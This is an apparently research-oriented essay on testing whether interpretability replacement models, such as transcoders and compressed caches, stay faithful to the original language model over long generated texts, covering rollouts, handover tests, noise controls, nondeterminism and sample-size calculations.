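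Accuracy was usually higher when reconstruction was better, and the best case in the table lost only 1.2 percentage points. But the second and third rows differ in accuracy by 3.6 points despite having the same variance explained. Likewise, the a priori scores of Wu and Lele's turbulence closures did not fully determine their simulation errors, which differed by much more than these accuracies.

Classification is also an easier test than text generation. The model chooses one label from a short list, so its internal state can change considerably without affecting the answer. The model also never reads its answer back as input.

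### Why a local replacement model always passes

A local replacement model's exact match with the original is no evidence that its transcoders are accurate, because they cancel out when the stored errors are added:

$$\mathrm{TC}(h') + \big[\mathrm{MLP}(h')-\mathrm{TC}(h')\big] = \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

A transcoder that always returned zero would match the original model just as well, because the error node would then contain the entire MLP output. Useful scores have to measure how much the error nodes contribute to the output, or how the model responds to a disturbance.

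A circuit can depend heavily on its error nodes. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors* examined circuits built from SAE features in Gemma-2 2B, on a task that requires choosing between singular and plural verbs. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream damaged the circuits much more than removing those for the MLP and attention outputs. Replacing the error nodes' values with those from a contrasting sentence also pushed the model towards the other verb form, which suggests that they held information about the particular sentence. They may also have kept later activations in their usual range.

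A local replacement model also cannot generate text by itself because, as Barez and colleagues explain, it takes its frozen values and error corrections from the original model's pass on the prompt. Given a 50-token prompt, it can produce a distribution for token 51, and a program can sample from it. To predict token 52, it needs the error at position 51 for every layer, new rescaling factors, and the attention weights from position 51 to earlier positions. The forward pass on the prompt contains none of these.

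Running the original model on the extended text would supply the missing values. The local replacement model would then match the original again at token 52 and every later token, because the original would correct it each time. With the same random draws, the two rollouts would be identical, however inaccurate the transcoders were.

Reusing old values doesn't work, because the error stored at position 50 belongs to a different token in a different context. Leaving out the errors and letting the model calculate its own attention gives the ordinary replacement model, with all its inaccuracies. That version can run on its own, and it is the one to use in a free-running test. *DifFRACT* ran a model this way for four denoising steps, with all 32 MLPs of an image generator replaced.

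## Let the replacement model write its own text

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a replacement model "should be capable of fully explaining behavior on its own", but they measure this with KL divergence and top-token accuracy, which score next-token predictions. In the experiments that come closest to a free-running test of such a model, researchers put approximations into a language model's memory, an image generator and a reasoning model, then let each altered system run on its own output.

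### A compressed memory that failed on long answers

O'Neill and Reid built a codec, a pair of functions that compress data and restore it, to shrink a model's cache of keys and values. They were not trying to interpret anything, and the numbers the codec stores have no readable meaning. But the set-up is close to that of a replacement model. They froze a trained model, put an approximation into one part of it, fitted the approximation to the unmodified model's behaviour on given text, and then let the result generate.

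The main model, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer. It passes each token through the same 24 layers four times, and each pass stores its own keys and values, so the cache is as large as that of a 96-layer model. For each token, layer and attention head, the codec compresses the vectors from all four passes into one shorter vector, then uses it to rebuild an approximation of each original. The model's weights stay fixed, and the codec is trained mainly to minimise the KL divergence between the unmodified model's predictions and the compressed model's.

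O'Neill and Reid tested long answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. They then added a stage of on-policy training, in which the compressed model writes its own answers and the frozen model computes next-token probabilities for that text. Training adjusts the codec so that the compressed model's probabilities match the frozen model's, without checking whether the answers are right.

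| Compression | Solved before on-policy training | Solved after | No final answer before | No final answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – | 2% | – |
| 3.2× | 46% | 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 4× | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| 5.33× | 53% | 69% | 12% | 3% |
| 10.67× | 65% | 69% | 9% | 7% |
| 21.33× | 66% | 62% | 11% | 5% |

At 3.2× compression, the codec lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and on-policy training restored 24 of them. Training did not enlarge the codec, so most of the loss did not come from limited capacity. At 21.33×, on-policy training halved the share of missing answers but did not raise accuracy. O'Neill and Reid infer that the smallest codec had already discarded information the task needs.

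They also grouped the answers at 3.2× by length. The unmodified model's accuracy fell gradually as answers got longer, and the on-policy codec followed it closely. The earlier codec lagged further behind on longer answers, and its share of missing answers jumped in the longest group. O'Neill and Reid attribute this to errors that compound through the text the model writes.

That explanation is plausible, but the length groups don't prove it. A run that never finishes automatically falls in the longest group. The first training stage also used sequences of 512 tokens, so the codec might have done badly at position 1,500 even on perfect text. Another of their tests shows that length can hurt accuracy even when the model didn't write the context. They hid a five-digit number in filler and asked for it at the end. At 10.67× compression, the model always found the number in contexts of up to about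 16,000 tokens, but only 80 percent of the time at twice that length.

Performance was much better on short answers. With answers limited to 256 tokens, a codec with 4× compression solved as many GSM8K school maths problems as the unmodified model. Length is only one possible reason for the difference, because these problems are also easier than those in MATH-500, and this may not be the same trained codec that solved 43 percent of MATH-500.

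Before on-policy training, the two heaviest compression settings gave the best long answers. We can't tell whether this is a reversed ranking like that of the two channel-flow networks that Benjamin and Iaccarino compared, because O'Neill and Reid list no KL divergence for these codecs. The KL values in their other tables belong to separately chosen codecs, some of which they ran with a different decoding program. One of those tables gives 72 percent on MATH-500 at 3.2×, compared with 46 percent here, and the paper does not explain the difference.

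Better evidence comes from a table of KL and GSM8K scores for the same codecs. Four codecs had nearly the same KL on held-out text, between 0.122 and 0.128 nats per token, but their GSM8K scores were 18, 52, 68 and 74 percent. The three lowest-scoring codecs compressed the cache across attention heads, while the highest-scoring one compressed it across loops. The exact scores are uncertain because the samples were small and the scoring was strict about answer format, but a 56-point gap is hard to attribute to noise. This closely resembles Wu and Lele's finding that turbulence closures with nearly equal a priori errors produced very different simulations.

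The same table includes a cruder method that stores keys and values with fewer bits. At 5.33× compression, it scored 62.1 percent on a group of multiple-choice tests, compared with 64.6 percent for the unmodified model. Those tests only compare the probabilities of given answers. On GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answer, the score fell from 79.4 to 12.2 percent.

### An image generator running on transcoders

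*DifFRACT* tested transcoders in three image generators that remove noise in steps, with each step taking the previous step's output as its input. In each generator, it replaced the separate image and text MLPs in the first 16 blocks, 32 MLPs in total, and left the later blocks unchanged. FLUX.1[schnell], the main model, has 41 of these later blocks.

Two tests on 512 prompts compared the final image with the original generator's before decoding into pixels. One ran the transcoders at every step with no stored errors. The other used a local replacement model, which includes stored errors, at a single step and the original generator at the rest. The table gives average cosine similarities.

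| Generator | Steps | Every step, no stored errors | First step only, stored errors | One late step only, stored errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell] | 4 | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 50 | 0.838 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| SD3.5-medium | 40 | 0.922 | 0.960 | 1.000 |

In the sample images from FLUX.1[schnell], the full replacement kept the composition and object placement, and most differences were in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

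The two tests differ both in how many steps they replace and in their use of stored errors, so the drop from 0.985 to 0.784 can't be attributed to the number of steps alone. With stored errors, the single-step runs match the original except for numerical rounding. Separating the two effects would require running the transcoders one step at a time without stored errors, and *DifFRACT* does not report that test.

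The single-step runs still show how the generator amplifies errors. In FLUX.1[schnell], a rounding error from the first step ended up with a mean squared size about 300 times that of one from the last step. If each step introduces about the same amount of rounding error, errors grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 per step, which would be $\rho$ in the one-line model of deviations described earlier. A large error may not grow as fast as a tiny one.

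The generators with 40 and 50 steps stayed closer to their originals than the one with four, so more steps did not mean a worse result. But their steps are smaller, and the transcoders for SD3.5-medium use many more active features and reconstruct the image MLPs more accurately. An image generator also doesn't have to select a token at each step, as a language model does.

### Language models that kept writing

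The closest test on a language model is by Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, which studies what changes inside a model when further training teaches it to reason at length. They took a 28-layer reasoning model and replaced its MLPs with those of the base model it came from. Beside each base MLP they ran a small transcoder, or adapter, that supplied the difference between that MLP and the trained one. They trained all the adapters together inside the running model, so each learned from inputs that earlier adapters had altered. The training text, however, came from a third model.

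Hu and colleagues compared top tokens on five million tokens that the reasoning model had written. They also let each altered model answer problems from four maths and science sets, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer. To detect repetition, they used a program to check whether one short phrase filled more than a quarter of any 200-token stretch.

| Model | Top token differs from the reasoning model's | Repetitive answers, average | Repetitive answers, AIME25 |
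|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | – | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary MLPs trained to imitate it | 8.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Adapters, about 10 active features per layer | 9.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Adapters, about 0.1 active features per layer | 13.6% | 12.0% | 26.7% |
| Base MLPs without adapters | 28.5% | 31.6% | 44.3% |

These results show that a model can disagree with the original on about one token in ten and still write thousands of coherent tokens in a free-running test. The adapters' answers were about as long as the reasoning model's, from around 4,000 tokens on MATH-500 to 13,000 on AIME25, a set of harder competition problems. The adapters typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy that reasoning training had added.

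The teacher-forced scores also put the models in roughly the right order, but they understated the differences. The best adapters had almost the same top-token error as the ordinary MLPs (9.2 percent versus 8.5 percent) but gave nearly three times as many repetitive answers. Accuracy also obscured much of the difference, since it varied far less between adapters than repetition did. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because repetition tends to occur on problems the model would have got wrong anyway. They measured the length of each repetitive answer only up to where the repetition began, so the close match in length excludes the repeated text.

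Length alone probably doesn't account for the repetition. With about 1.4 active features per layer, 2.4 percent of the MATH-500 answers became repetitive. If the risk per token were the same on AIME25, about 8 percent of its longer answers would have become repetitive, but 17.7 percent did. Harder problems may raise the risk per token, or that risk may grow as an answer gets longer.

The main limit of this experiment is that it keeps the base model's MLPs. The adapters only have to supply what reasoning training changed, which Hu and colleagues describe as much easier to approximate than a whole MLP. In a model whose MLPs are all replaced by transcoders, the transcoders have to approximate whole MLPs.

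*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) describes a test on a much smaller system, a six-layer transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. The researchers replaced the residual stream with its SAE reconstruction while the model wrote. With their largest SAEs, over 97 percent of the molecules were still chemically valid, whichever layer they chose. However, the training figures imply only about 40 tokens per molecule, and the same risk per token would leave fewer than half of the texts intact after 1,000 tokens. Validity also doesn't show whether the original model would have written similar molecules.

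### Setting up the run

The procedure below is a recommendation, though parts of it come from the experiments above.

Researchers should first write down what the replacement model is supposed to explain and over how many tokens. Suppose they claim that certain transcoder features carry a subtotal from the line where the model writes it to the line where the model uses it, 300 tokens later. The run then has to cover at least those 300 tokens, and researchers should check whether the right subtotal appears at the end. Setting the length and the test in advance prevents them from stopping at whatever length gives the best result.

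The main run should replace every layer that the claim covers. Runs that replace fewer layers, such as the last quarter and then the last half, can then help locate a fault. Hu and colleagues did this on given text, switching on the first $k$ adapted layers, the last $k$, or one layer alone. The divergence was always lower than with every layer adapted, which suggests that later adapters were not simply compensating for the mistakes of earlier ones. Poduval and colleagues' overinteraction measure can also guide the choice of layers, but they calculated it on given text too, so the choice needs checking in a rollout.

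The choice of which model processes the prompt also matters, because that model fills the cache used to generate every later token. If the original does it, the replacement starts with accurate keys and values, and any damage comes from its own writing. If the replacement does it, the test covers the whole model, but a failure might come from errors in processing the prompt. *Line of Sight* (2025), which put an SAE into a model that answers questions about images, shows how much this can matter. Accuracy fell slightly when the SAE handled only the image tokens, but it dropped to near chance and the answers became incoherent when the SAE handled every token. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the image captions used in training and the multiple-choice questions used in the test. If so, the trouble began before the model wrote anything. It is best to run both versions and report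 them separately.

The same decision applies to the tokens that the model writes. On MATH-500, O'Neill and Reid's program first captured the frozen model's own keys and values, then compressed them and ran the model again on the compressed copies. The failures they saw therefore probably came more from the generated text than from errors building up inside the cache. A complete replacement model would be exposed to both, because its transcoders don't get a clean copy of the original model's keys and values.

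Researchers can then continue each run for 1,000 tokens and score it after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. How the scores change with length matters more than any single score. The table compares two hypothetical replacement models. The first has a 0.1 percent chance of failing permanently at each token. The second fails immediately on one prompt in ten and never fails on the others.

| Tokens written | Intact, small risk at every token | Intact, one prompt in ten fails at once |
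|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 90% |

At 100 tokens the two are practically indistinguishable. The model that does much worse at 1,000 tokens would score better on a test of only one token. If the original would have finished its answer before a given length, the score at that length should be the finished answer's score. Grouping the runs by the length they reached would bring back the problem with O'Neill and Reid's length groups.

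### Controls for a long run

A rollout needs baselines to show how much of the damage comes from the transcoders. One baseline is how much the original model varies between runs, since its answers to the same prompt also differ.

Another check is a run with the stored errors added back at every token. This tests the software, not the transcoders, because any difference from the original must come from rounding or a bug. *DifFRACT* found that rounding alone could reduce the similarity of the final image to 0.985. In a language model, rounding could change which token the sampler picks when two are almost tied, and the texts would then diverge for a reason unrelated to interpretability.

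The most useful control gives the original model random errors as large as the transcoders' errors. At each layer and token, the program runs the true MLP and the transcoder on the same input, measures the length of the transcoder's error, and adds a vector of that length to the true output:

$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{MLP}(h') + \|e\|\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}, \qquad e = \mathrm{TC}(h') - \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

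Here $r$ is a transcoder error that the researchers recorded at the same layer on an unrelated token. Lee and Heimersheim's work on SAE errors suggests that the model would tolerate random noise too easily, whereas an error from another token has a realistic direction but no connection to the current text.

If the original model with borrowed errors fails about as badly as the replacement model, the size of the errors is enough to explain the failure, and more accurate transcoders should help. If the original still writes well while the replacement fails, the transcoders' errors are harmful because of how they depend on the context. A second version of the test can keep the same $r$ at each layer for the whole run, which imitates a transcoder that pushes every token in the same direction, such as towards ending the answer.

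Two more controls could follow Hu and colleagues' comparison models. Their base MLPs without adapters show how the model behaves if the sparse part does nothing. They also trained ordinary MLPs to imitate the reasoning model. These show how much of the gap remains without sparsity, and so how much may come from the training data. For transcoders, the equivalents would be a model whose MLPs always return their average output and one whose MLPs are dense networks trained on the same records.

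### Who wrote the text, and who predicts next

A bad rollout alone doesn't show whether the replacement model makes bad steps, meaning it predicts poorly even on text the original wrote, or drifts, meaning it predicts well on the original's text but poorly on its own. A two-by-two design separates these causes. Both models write answers to the same prompts, and then both predict the next token throughout both sets of answers. Each model reads the whole text afresh, so its cache contains only its own keys and values. The comparison is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on each set.

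| Divergence on the original's text | Divergence on the replacement's text | Likely cause of a bad rollout |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Bad steps |
| Low | High | Drift |
| Low | Low | A rare mistake that later text builds on |
| High | Low | Bad steps, followed by very predictable text |

The result in the third row can occur when the replacement writes one wrong digit in a long calculation and makes no other mistake. Both models may then carry the wrong digit forward and agree on nearly every token, which keeps the average divergence low even though the answer is wrong.

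The two models can agree closely on worthless text when it is repetitive, as in the last row. Once a phrase has appeared ten times, the original model may also predict an eleventh. Researchers should therefore score repetitive stretches separately, with a detector like the one Hu and colleagues used.

A fair comparison also tests the replacement at the same position in the original's text and in its own, such as token 800, because the replacement may get worse late in any text. The MATH-500 results lack this comparison. If O'Neill and Reid's first codec had a low divergence at token 1,500 of the unmodified model's answers and a high one at token 1,500 of its own, that would be good evidence of drift. High divergence on both would suggest that the short training sequences were the cause instead.

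Even then, the replacement's text might be harder to predict, so that any two slightly different models would disagree more on it. If the original with borrowed errors also diverges more from the unaltered original on this text, and by just as much, the text is harder to predict. If only the replacement's divergence rises, the transcoders work poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Comparing clean-input with sequential replacement on the same text can then show whether the unfamiliar text or the altered activations cause the problem.

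### Handing the text back to the original

Unlike next-token divergence, a handover test shows whether a mistake affects the final answer. One model starts the text and the other finishes it. This extends the estimate of $u$ described earlier, where the original takes over after a single wrong token. Here the replacement writes the first 10, 100 or 500 tokens, the original completes the answer, and researchers compare the results with answers the original wrote alone. They also run the reverse, with the original starting and the replacement finishing.

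The table gives invented success rates for a handover after 500 tokens. The replacement does about equally badly in all three cases when it writes the whole text.

| Who starts, who finishes | Bad steps | Drift | Lasting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Original, replacement | 55% | 77% | 77% |
| Replacement, original | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| Replacement, replacement | 53% | 50% | 50% |

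If the fault is bad steps, the replacement spoils the second half even after a good opening, but the original can recover from a poor opening. If the fault is a lasting mistake, the original can't recover from the replacement's opening, perhaps because that opening contains a wrong digit or uses a method that doesn't work. Both faults can occur together, and then both mixed rows would have low scores.

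The sign of drift is that each half causes little damage by itself and the two together cause a lot. The extra damage is

$$S_{QQ} - S_{PQ} - S_{QP} + S_{PP}$$

where $S$ is the success rate, the first letter is the model that starts and the second is the one that finishes, with $P$ for the original and $Q$ for the replacement. In the drift column this is $50-77-76+80 = -23$ points. In the other two columns it is 0 and 1.

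A negative number does not prove drift. If a problem can still be solved after one slip but not after two, one slip in each half will cause failure even though the replacement predicts no worse on its own text. The handover result should therefore be read alongside the next-token divergences, which would stay low on both sets of text here.

Moving the handover point shows when the damage occurs. If the original model writes a good ending when it takes over at token 100 but a bad one when it takes over at token 500, researchers can look for the harmful choice between those points. A sudden drop in quality as the handover moves later suggests a single bad token, while a gradual drop suggests many small changes. Timing also mattered in image generation. When *DifFRACT* suppressed the features for "cat" during the first two of four steps, the cat disappeared from 72 percent of images, but suppressing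 them during the last two steps never removed it.

When the original model takes over from the replacement, it can either recompute the keys and values from the text so far or continue with the replacement's cache. Recomputing removes the replacement's internal errors and keeps only its text. If the original succeeds after recomputing but fails with the replacement's cache, the text was sound and the damage was in the cached keys and values. If it fails both ways, the replacement had already written something that the original could not recover from.

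## Score generations against the original model's own variation

Rollouts and handover tests both produce a set of texts from each model, and researchers have to decide whether the two sets agree. Exact token match is the wrong standard for long texts, because two runs of the original model don't match each other either.

### Why turbulence researchers compare averages

Turbulent flow is chaotic, so a tiny difference between two flows grows exponentially until their details are unrelated. Senoner, García and colleagues (2008), in *The growth of rounding errors and the repetitivity of Large Eddy Simulation*, ran the same coarse simulation of channel flow on four processors and then on eight. This changed only the order in which the computer added certain numbers, and therefore how it rounded the results. In the flow's own time units, the two velocity fields looked identical at time 7.7, visibly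 different at 18.4 and totally different at 26.1. But both runs had the same average velocity at each distance from the wall, and the same typical size of fluctuations around it.

More precise arithmetic made the initial difference smaller, but the difference still grew at the same rate and reached the same final size. In a non-turbulent flow, the difference stayed around $10^{-12}$ metres per second.

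Researchers therefore judge closures by statistics such as the mean velocity profile and the energy spectrum, which gives the energy in motions of each size. In *Frame invariant neural network closures for Kraichnan turbulence*, Pawar, San and colleagues (2022) ran each closure from five starting states and plotted the average with a band of one standard deviation. One network's simulations blew up at around time 2.5, but the spectrum already showed energy building up in the smallest motions at time 2.

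### The best that a closure can do

Many detailed flows look the same once smoothed. Those flows go on to develop differently, and a closure has no way of telling which of them it should follow. Jacob Langford and Robert Moser worked out the best possible response in *Optimal LES formulations for isotropic turbulence* (1999). Their ideal closure averages the missing term over all the detailed flows that fit. Ephrati (2024), in *Probabilistic data-driven turbulence closure modelling by assimilating statistics*, writes it as

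$$m(w) = \big\langle M(u)\,\big|\,\tilde{u} = w\big\rangle$$

where $w$ is the current coarse flow, $u$ is a detailed flow, $\tilde{u}$ is its smoothed version and $M(u)$ is its true missing term.

Langford and Moser showed that a simulation with this closure would exactly reproduce every statistic that involves a single moment in time, including the energy spectrum. Its error in the momentary rate of change would be as small as possible but, as Moser (2003) notes in a lecture, not zero. According to Moser and Adrian's *Development and Implementation of Practical Optimal LES Models*, a simulation matches all these statistics only if its closure is this average. Nobody can compute the average in practice, because the detailed flows would have to match the coarse flow everywhere at once.

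Langford and Moser approximated the ideal closure instead. Their approximations gave the exact energy transfer at each scale, but the errors in the predicted force were nearly as large as the force itself. They suggest the ideal closure may have errors just as large, which would explain why closures with poor a priori scores can produce reasonable simulations. They later ran simulations with such approximations and got an excellent match for the energy spectrum (Langford and Moser, 2004, *Optimal large-eddy simulation results for isotropic turbulence*).

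This result supports comparing long runs by their statistics, but it doesn't justify errors in a transcoder. A transcoder receives the MLP's entire input, which fully determines the MLP's output, so the smallest possible error is zero. The errors come from using few active features and from imperfect training. A replacement model could in principle match the original's next-token probabilities exactly, though its sampled texts would still differ from the original's.

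The guarantee for the ideal closure also covers only single moments, so it doesn't cover how long a vortex lasts, for example. Whether a generation ends in the right answer depends on the whole sequence, so researchers have to measure it directly.

### Two runs of the same language model

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) always picks the most likely token. This removes the randomness of sampling, but rounding can still make repeated runs differ.

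Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ comes to 100, because rounding removes each small number in turn, while $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ comes to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation on servers to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Graphics processors (GPUs) may split up a sum differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get a different answer when the server is busier. Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens, according to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. The effect of batch size is irregular. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt's output changed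 at token 58 in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on scores. They ran greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, and those for length are averaged over problems.

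| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.83 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

The first model writes long chains of reasoning and could use up to 32,768 tokens, while the second was limited to 2,048. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each one, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points across independent runs. Changing the hardware therefore moved the first model's score about as much as random sampling could, although an estimate from 12 runs is rough.

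Higher precision helped much more here than in the channel flow. On MATH-500, over 90 percent of the first model's outputs differed between set-ups in BF16, but only 2.2 percent did in FP32. Picking a token discards any error too small to change the choice, so higher precision can keep two runs identical for a whole answer instead of only delaying the point where they differ.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared greedy outputs in the 16-bit formats BF16 and FP16 and found that 49 to 100 percent differed, depending on the model and task. A small gap between the top two tokens predicted which outputs would change, but the size of the rounding error inside the model did not. Digits were eight times as common among the changed tokens as among tokens in general, so the changes were not all harmless differences in wording.

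Total accuracy can hide such changes. With one model, 19 of 100 maths problems changed between right and wrong, but accuracy moved only from 27 to 28 percent because ten became right and nine became wrong. Exact text match can instead count harmless differences as failures. On a set of programming problems, the same model's code gave the same outcome in both formats 97.6 percent of the time, but the text was identical only 26.2 percent of the time.

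Often, fewer than 19 percent of outcomes change. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) describes greedy reruns of four models on 6,596 versions of school maths questions. Between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the outcomes changed, about evenly in both directions.

Researchers should run both models with the same software, number format, hardware and batch size. This takes care because wide transcoders use a lot of memory, so the replacement model may need smaller batches or more GPUs. Some software prevents batch size from changing the output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that also works with random sampling and is about 34 percent slower on average. The slowdown is worth accepting in the software check with stored errors, where the two texts should be identical. For ordinary comparisons, Yuan and colleagues recommend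 using random sampling over several runs and reporting mean accuracy, average length and error bars.

### What to measure

No single measure catches every kind of failure, so a report on long generations should include several.

| Measure | Failures it catches | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Mistakes that change the answer | Solving different problems but the same number |
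| Share of unfinished answers | Endless loops, lost calculations | Answers that stop too early |
| Length | Stopping too early or too late | Short and long answers that cancel out |
| Repetition | Loops, including ones the model escapes | Fluent nonsense |
| Distribution of final answers | New kinds of wrong answer | The same answer reached by different steps |
| How often chosen features fire | Changes in internal steps | Features firing in the wrong places |

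Averages are especially risky for length. If the original always writes about 1,000 tokens, and the replacement writes 200 half the time and 1,800 the other half, their average lengths are equal. Reporting the 10th and 90th percentiles would show the difference. For a similar reason, Pawar and colleagues plotted whole distributions, which showed that their Smagorinsky closure missed the extreme vortices.

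The share of unfinished answers depends on the sampling temperature. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) counts answers that hit the length limit as a sign of endless loops. In eight of the ten models with a significant effect, the share fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, one model hit the limit in 4.8 percent of its answers with 200,000 tokens of context, but never with 32,000. A replacement model tested with greedy decoding could therefore show loops that the original model has too. Long, sensible answers can also hit the limit, so the repetition measure is needed to distinguish them from loops.

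The distribution of final answers shows whether the replacement makes the same mistakes as the original. Suppose the right answer is 12, and both models give it in 70 percent of runs. In the rest, the original gives 15 and the replacement gives 18. Their accuracy is equal, but the replacement makes an error that the original never makes, so it would be a poor guide to why the original fails.

Feature firing rates are probably the nearest equivalent of an energy spectrum. Researchers can run the transcoders' encoders on the original model's activations without changing its output, and record how often each chosen feature fires. They can compare these rates with those in the replacement's own rollouts. Counting in stretches of 100 tokens is better than counting over the whole answer, because a feature that fires steadily in the original might fire only near the start in the replacement.

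A replacement can match the original on every separate rate and still get the relations between them wrong. *A Posteriori Closure of Turbulence Models* (Freitas, Um and colleagues, 2026) tested a network closure, which supplies the scales left out of a simulation, in a shell model, a simplified form of turbulence with one variable for each size of motion. Averages of powers of the velocity, up to the sixth, closely matched the reference at every simulated scale. But the closure underestimated how often extreme energies occurred together in the simulated scales and the ones it supplied. For a language model, the equivalent check is to count how often two features fire together, such as one that stores a subtotal and one that uses it.

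### How many generations a comparison needs

Suppose the original model solves 74 percent of problems and researchers want to detect a fall to 69 percent. With $n$ independent generations from each model and an average success rate $p$, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The true difference $d$ must then be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

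$$n \approx \frac{2\times 2.8^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

With $p = 0.715$ and $d = 0.05$, $n$ is about 1,300 per model. These values come from the success rates that O'Neill and Reid measured on 500 problems for their unmodified model and two of their retrained codecs. A comparison of unpaired samples of 500 would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about 40 percent of the time.

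Pairing by prompt can reduce the number. Both models answer the same prompts, and only the prompts where one succeeds and the other fails say anything about the difference. If $b$ is the share that only the original solves and $c$ is the share that only the replacement solves, then $d = b - c$ and the number of prompts needed is

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,(b+c-d^2)}{d^2}$$

Detecting the same five-point fall takes about 460 prompts if the models disagree on 15 percent of them, and about 770 if they disagree on 25 percent.

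Du and colleagues tested a model on 600 problems against a version that used more precise arithmetic when the top token choices were nearly tied. The standard version solved 34 problems that the modified version missed, and the modified version solved 30 that the standard version missed. Their published margin of error for the difference in accuracy, about 3.6 points either way, treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Comparing the answers problem by problem reduces it to about 2.6 points, as much as nearly doubling the number of problems would.

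The original model's randomness limits the benefit of pairing. If the model solved half the problems 98 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, it would average 74 percent. Two sampled runs would disagree on 27 percent of problems, compared with 38 percent if its chance of success were the same on every problem. Pairing would then save only about 30 percent of the generations.

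Repeating the same prompts averages out sampling noise but doesn't show whether the result would hold for other prompts. Published run-to-run figures usually measure only sampling noise. For example, *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of mostly 2 points or less over five sampled runs, all on the same 300 questions per dataset (254 for one). *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports run-to-run variation below 0.5 percent for most of its tests over eight runs, but up to 5 percent for the small AIME sets.

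Researchers should also calculate the error in feature counts from differences between runs, because tokens from the same answer are not independent observations.

### Setting the pass mark

Comparing the original model with itself shows how large a difference can arise by chance. We recommend generating two sets of answers from the original, each as large as the set planned for the replacement, and calculating the difference between them on every measure. Repeating this with new runs, or with new random splits of a large pool of the original's answers, gives a range of differences that a perfect replacement would also produce.

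In the example with easy and hard problems, suppose each set of generations has one run for each of 500 prompts. The scores of two sets from the original model would differ by up to 4.6 points in 95 percent of comparisons. With four runs per prompt in each set, that range narrows to 2.3 points.

Falling inside this range is not enough to pass, because a small test gives a range so wide that almost any replacement would fall inside it. Researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference their claim allows, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and a margin of error of 2.3, a replacement that scores 2 points below the original passes, since the true gap is probably no more than 4.3, but one that scores 3 points below fails, because the gap could be 5.3.

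Du and colleagues used a one-sided test of this kind, with a 5-point tolerance, to check that their modification did not make the model worse. They note that the test meant little for their smallest model, which solved only 2.3 percent of problems and so could not fall by 5 points. A replacement model needs a two-sided test because it is supposed to explain the original, and solving noticeably more problems than the original is also a mismatch.

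Some measures always show a difference, even between two sets of runs from the same model. On the problem where the original answers 12 in 70 percent of runs and 15 in the rest, the share of 12s would differ by about 16 percentage points on average between two sets of ten original runs. Without comparing original runs with each other, researchers might blame the transcoders for a gap of this size.

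Using many measures also makes a false alarm more likely. If six independent measures each have a 5 percent chance of failing a perfect replacement, the chance that at least one fails it is 26 percent. Researchers can choose one main measure in advance or require stronger evidence before counting a result on any measure as a failure.

### Rare behaviours

The sample-size rule requires much larger samples for rare behaviours. If the original does something in one generation per thousand and the replacement does it twice as often, detecting the difference takes about 24,000 generations per model. If a behaviour never appears in 3,000 generations, its true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at 95 percent confidence.

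Researchers need far fewer runs if they start them just before the behaviour is likely to appear. They find texts in which the original showed the behaviour, cut them off shortly before it began, and have both models continue from there many times. If the original shows the behaviour in 40 percent of continuations and the replacement in 20 percent, about 84 continuations per model are enough to detect the difference. Researchers have to generate new continuations from the original too, because they selected its first ones for containing the behaviour.

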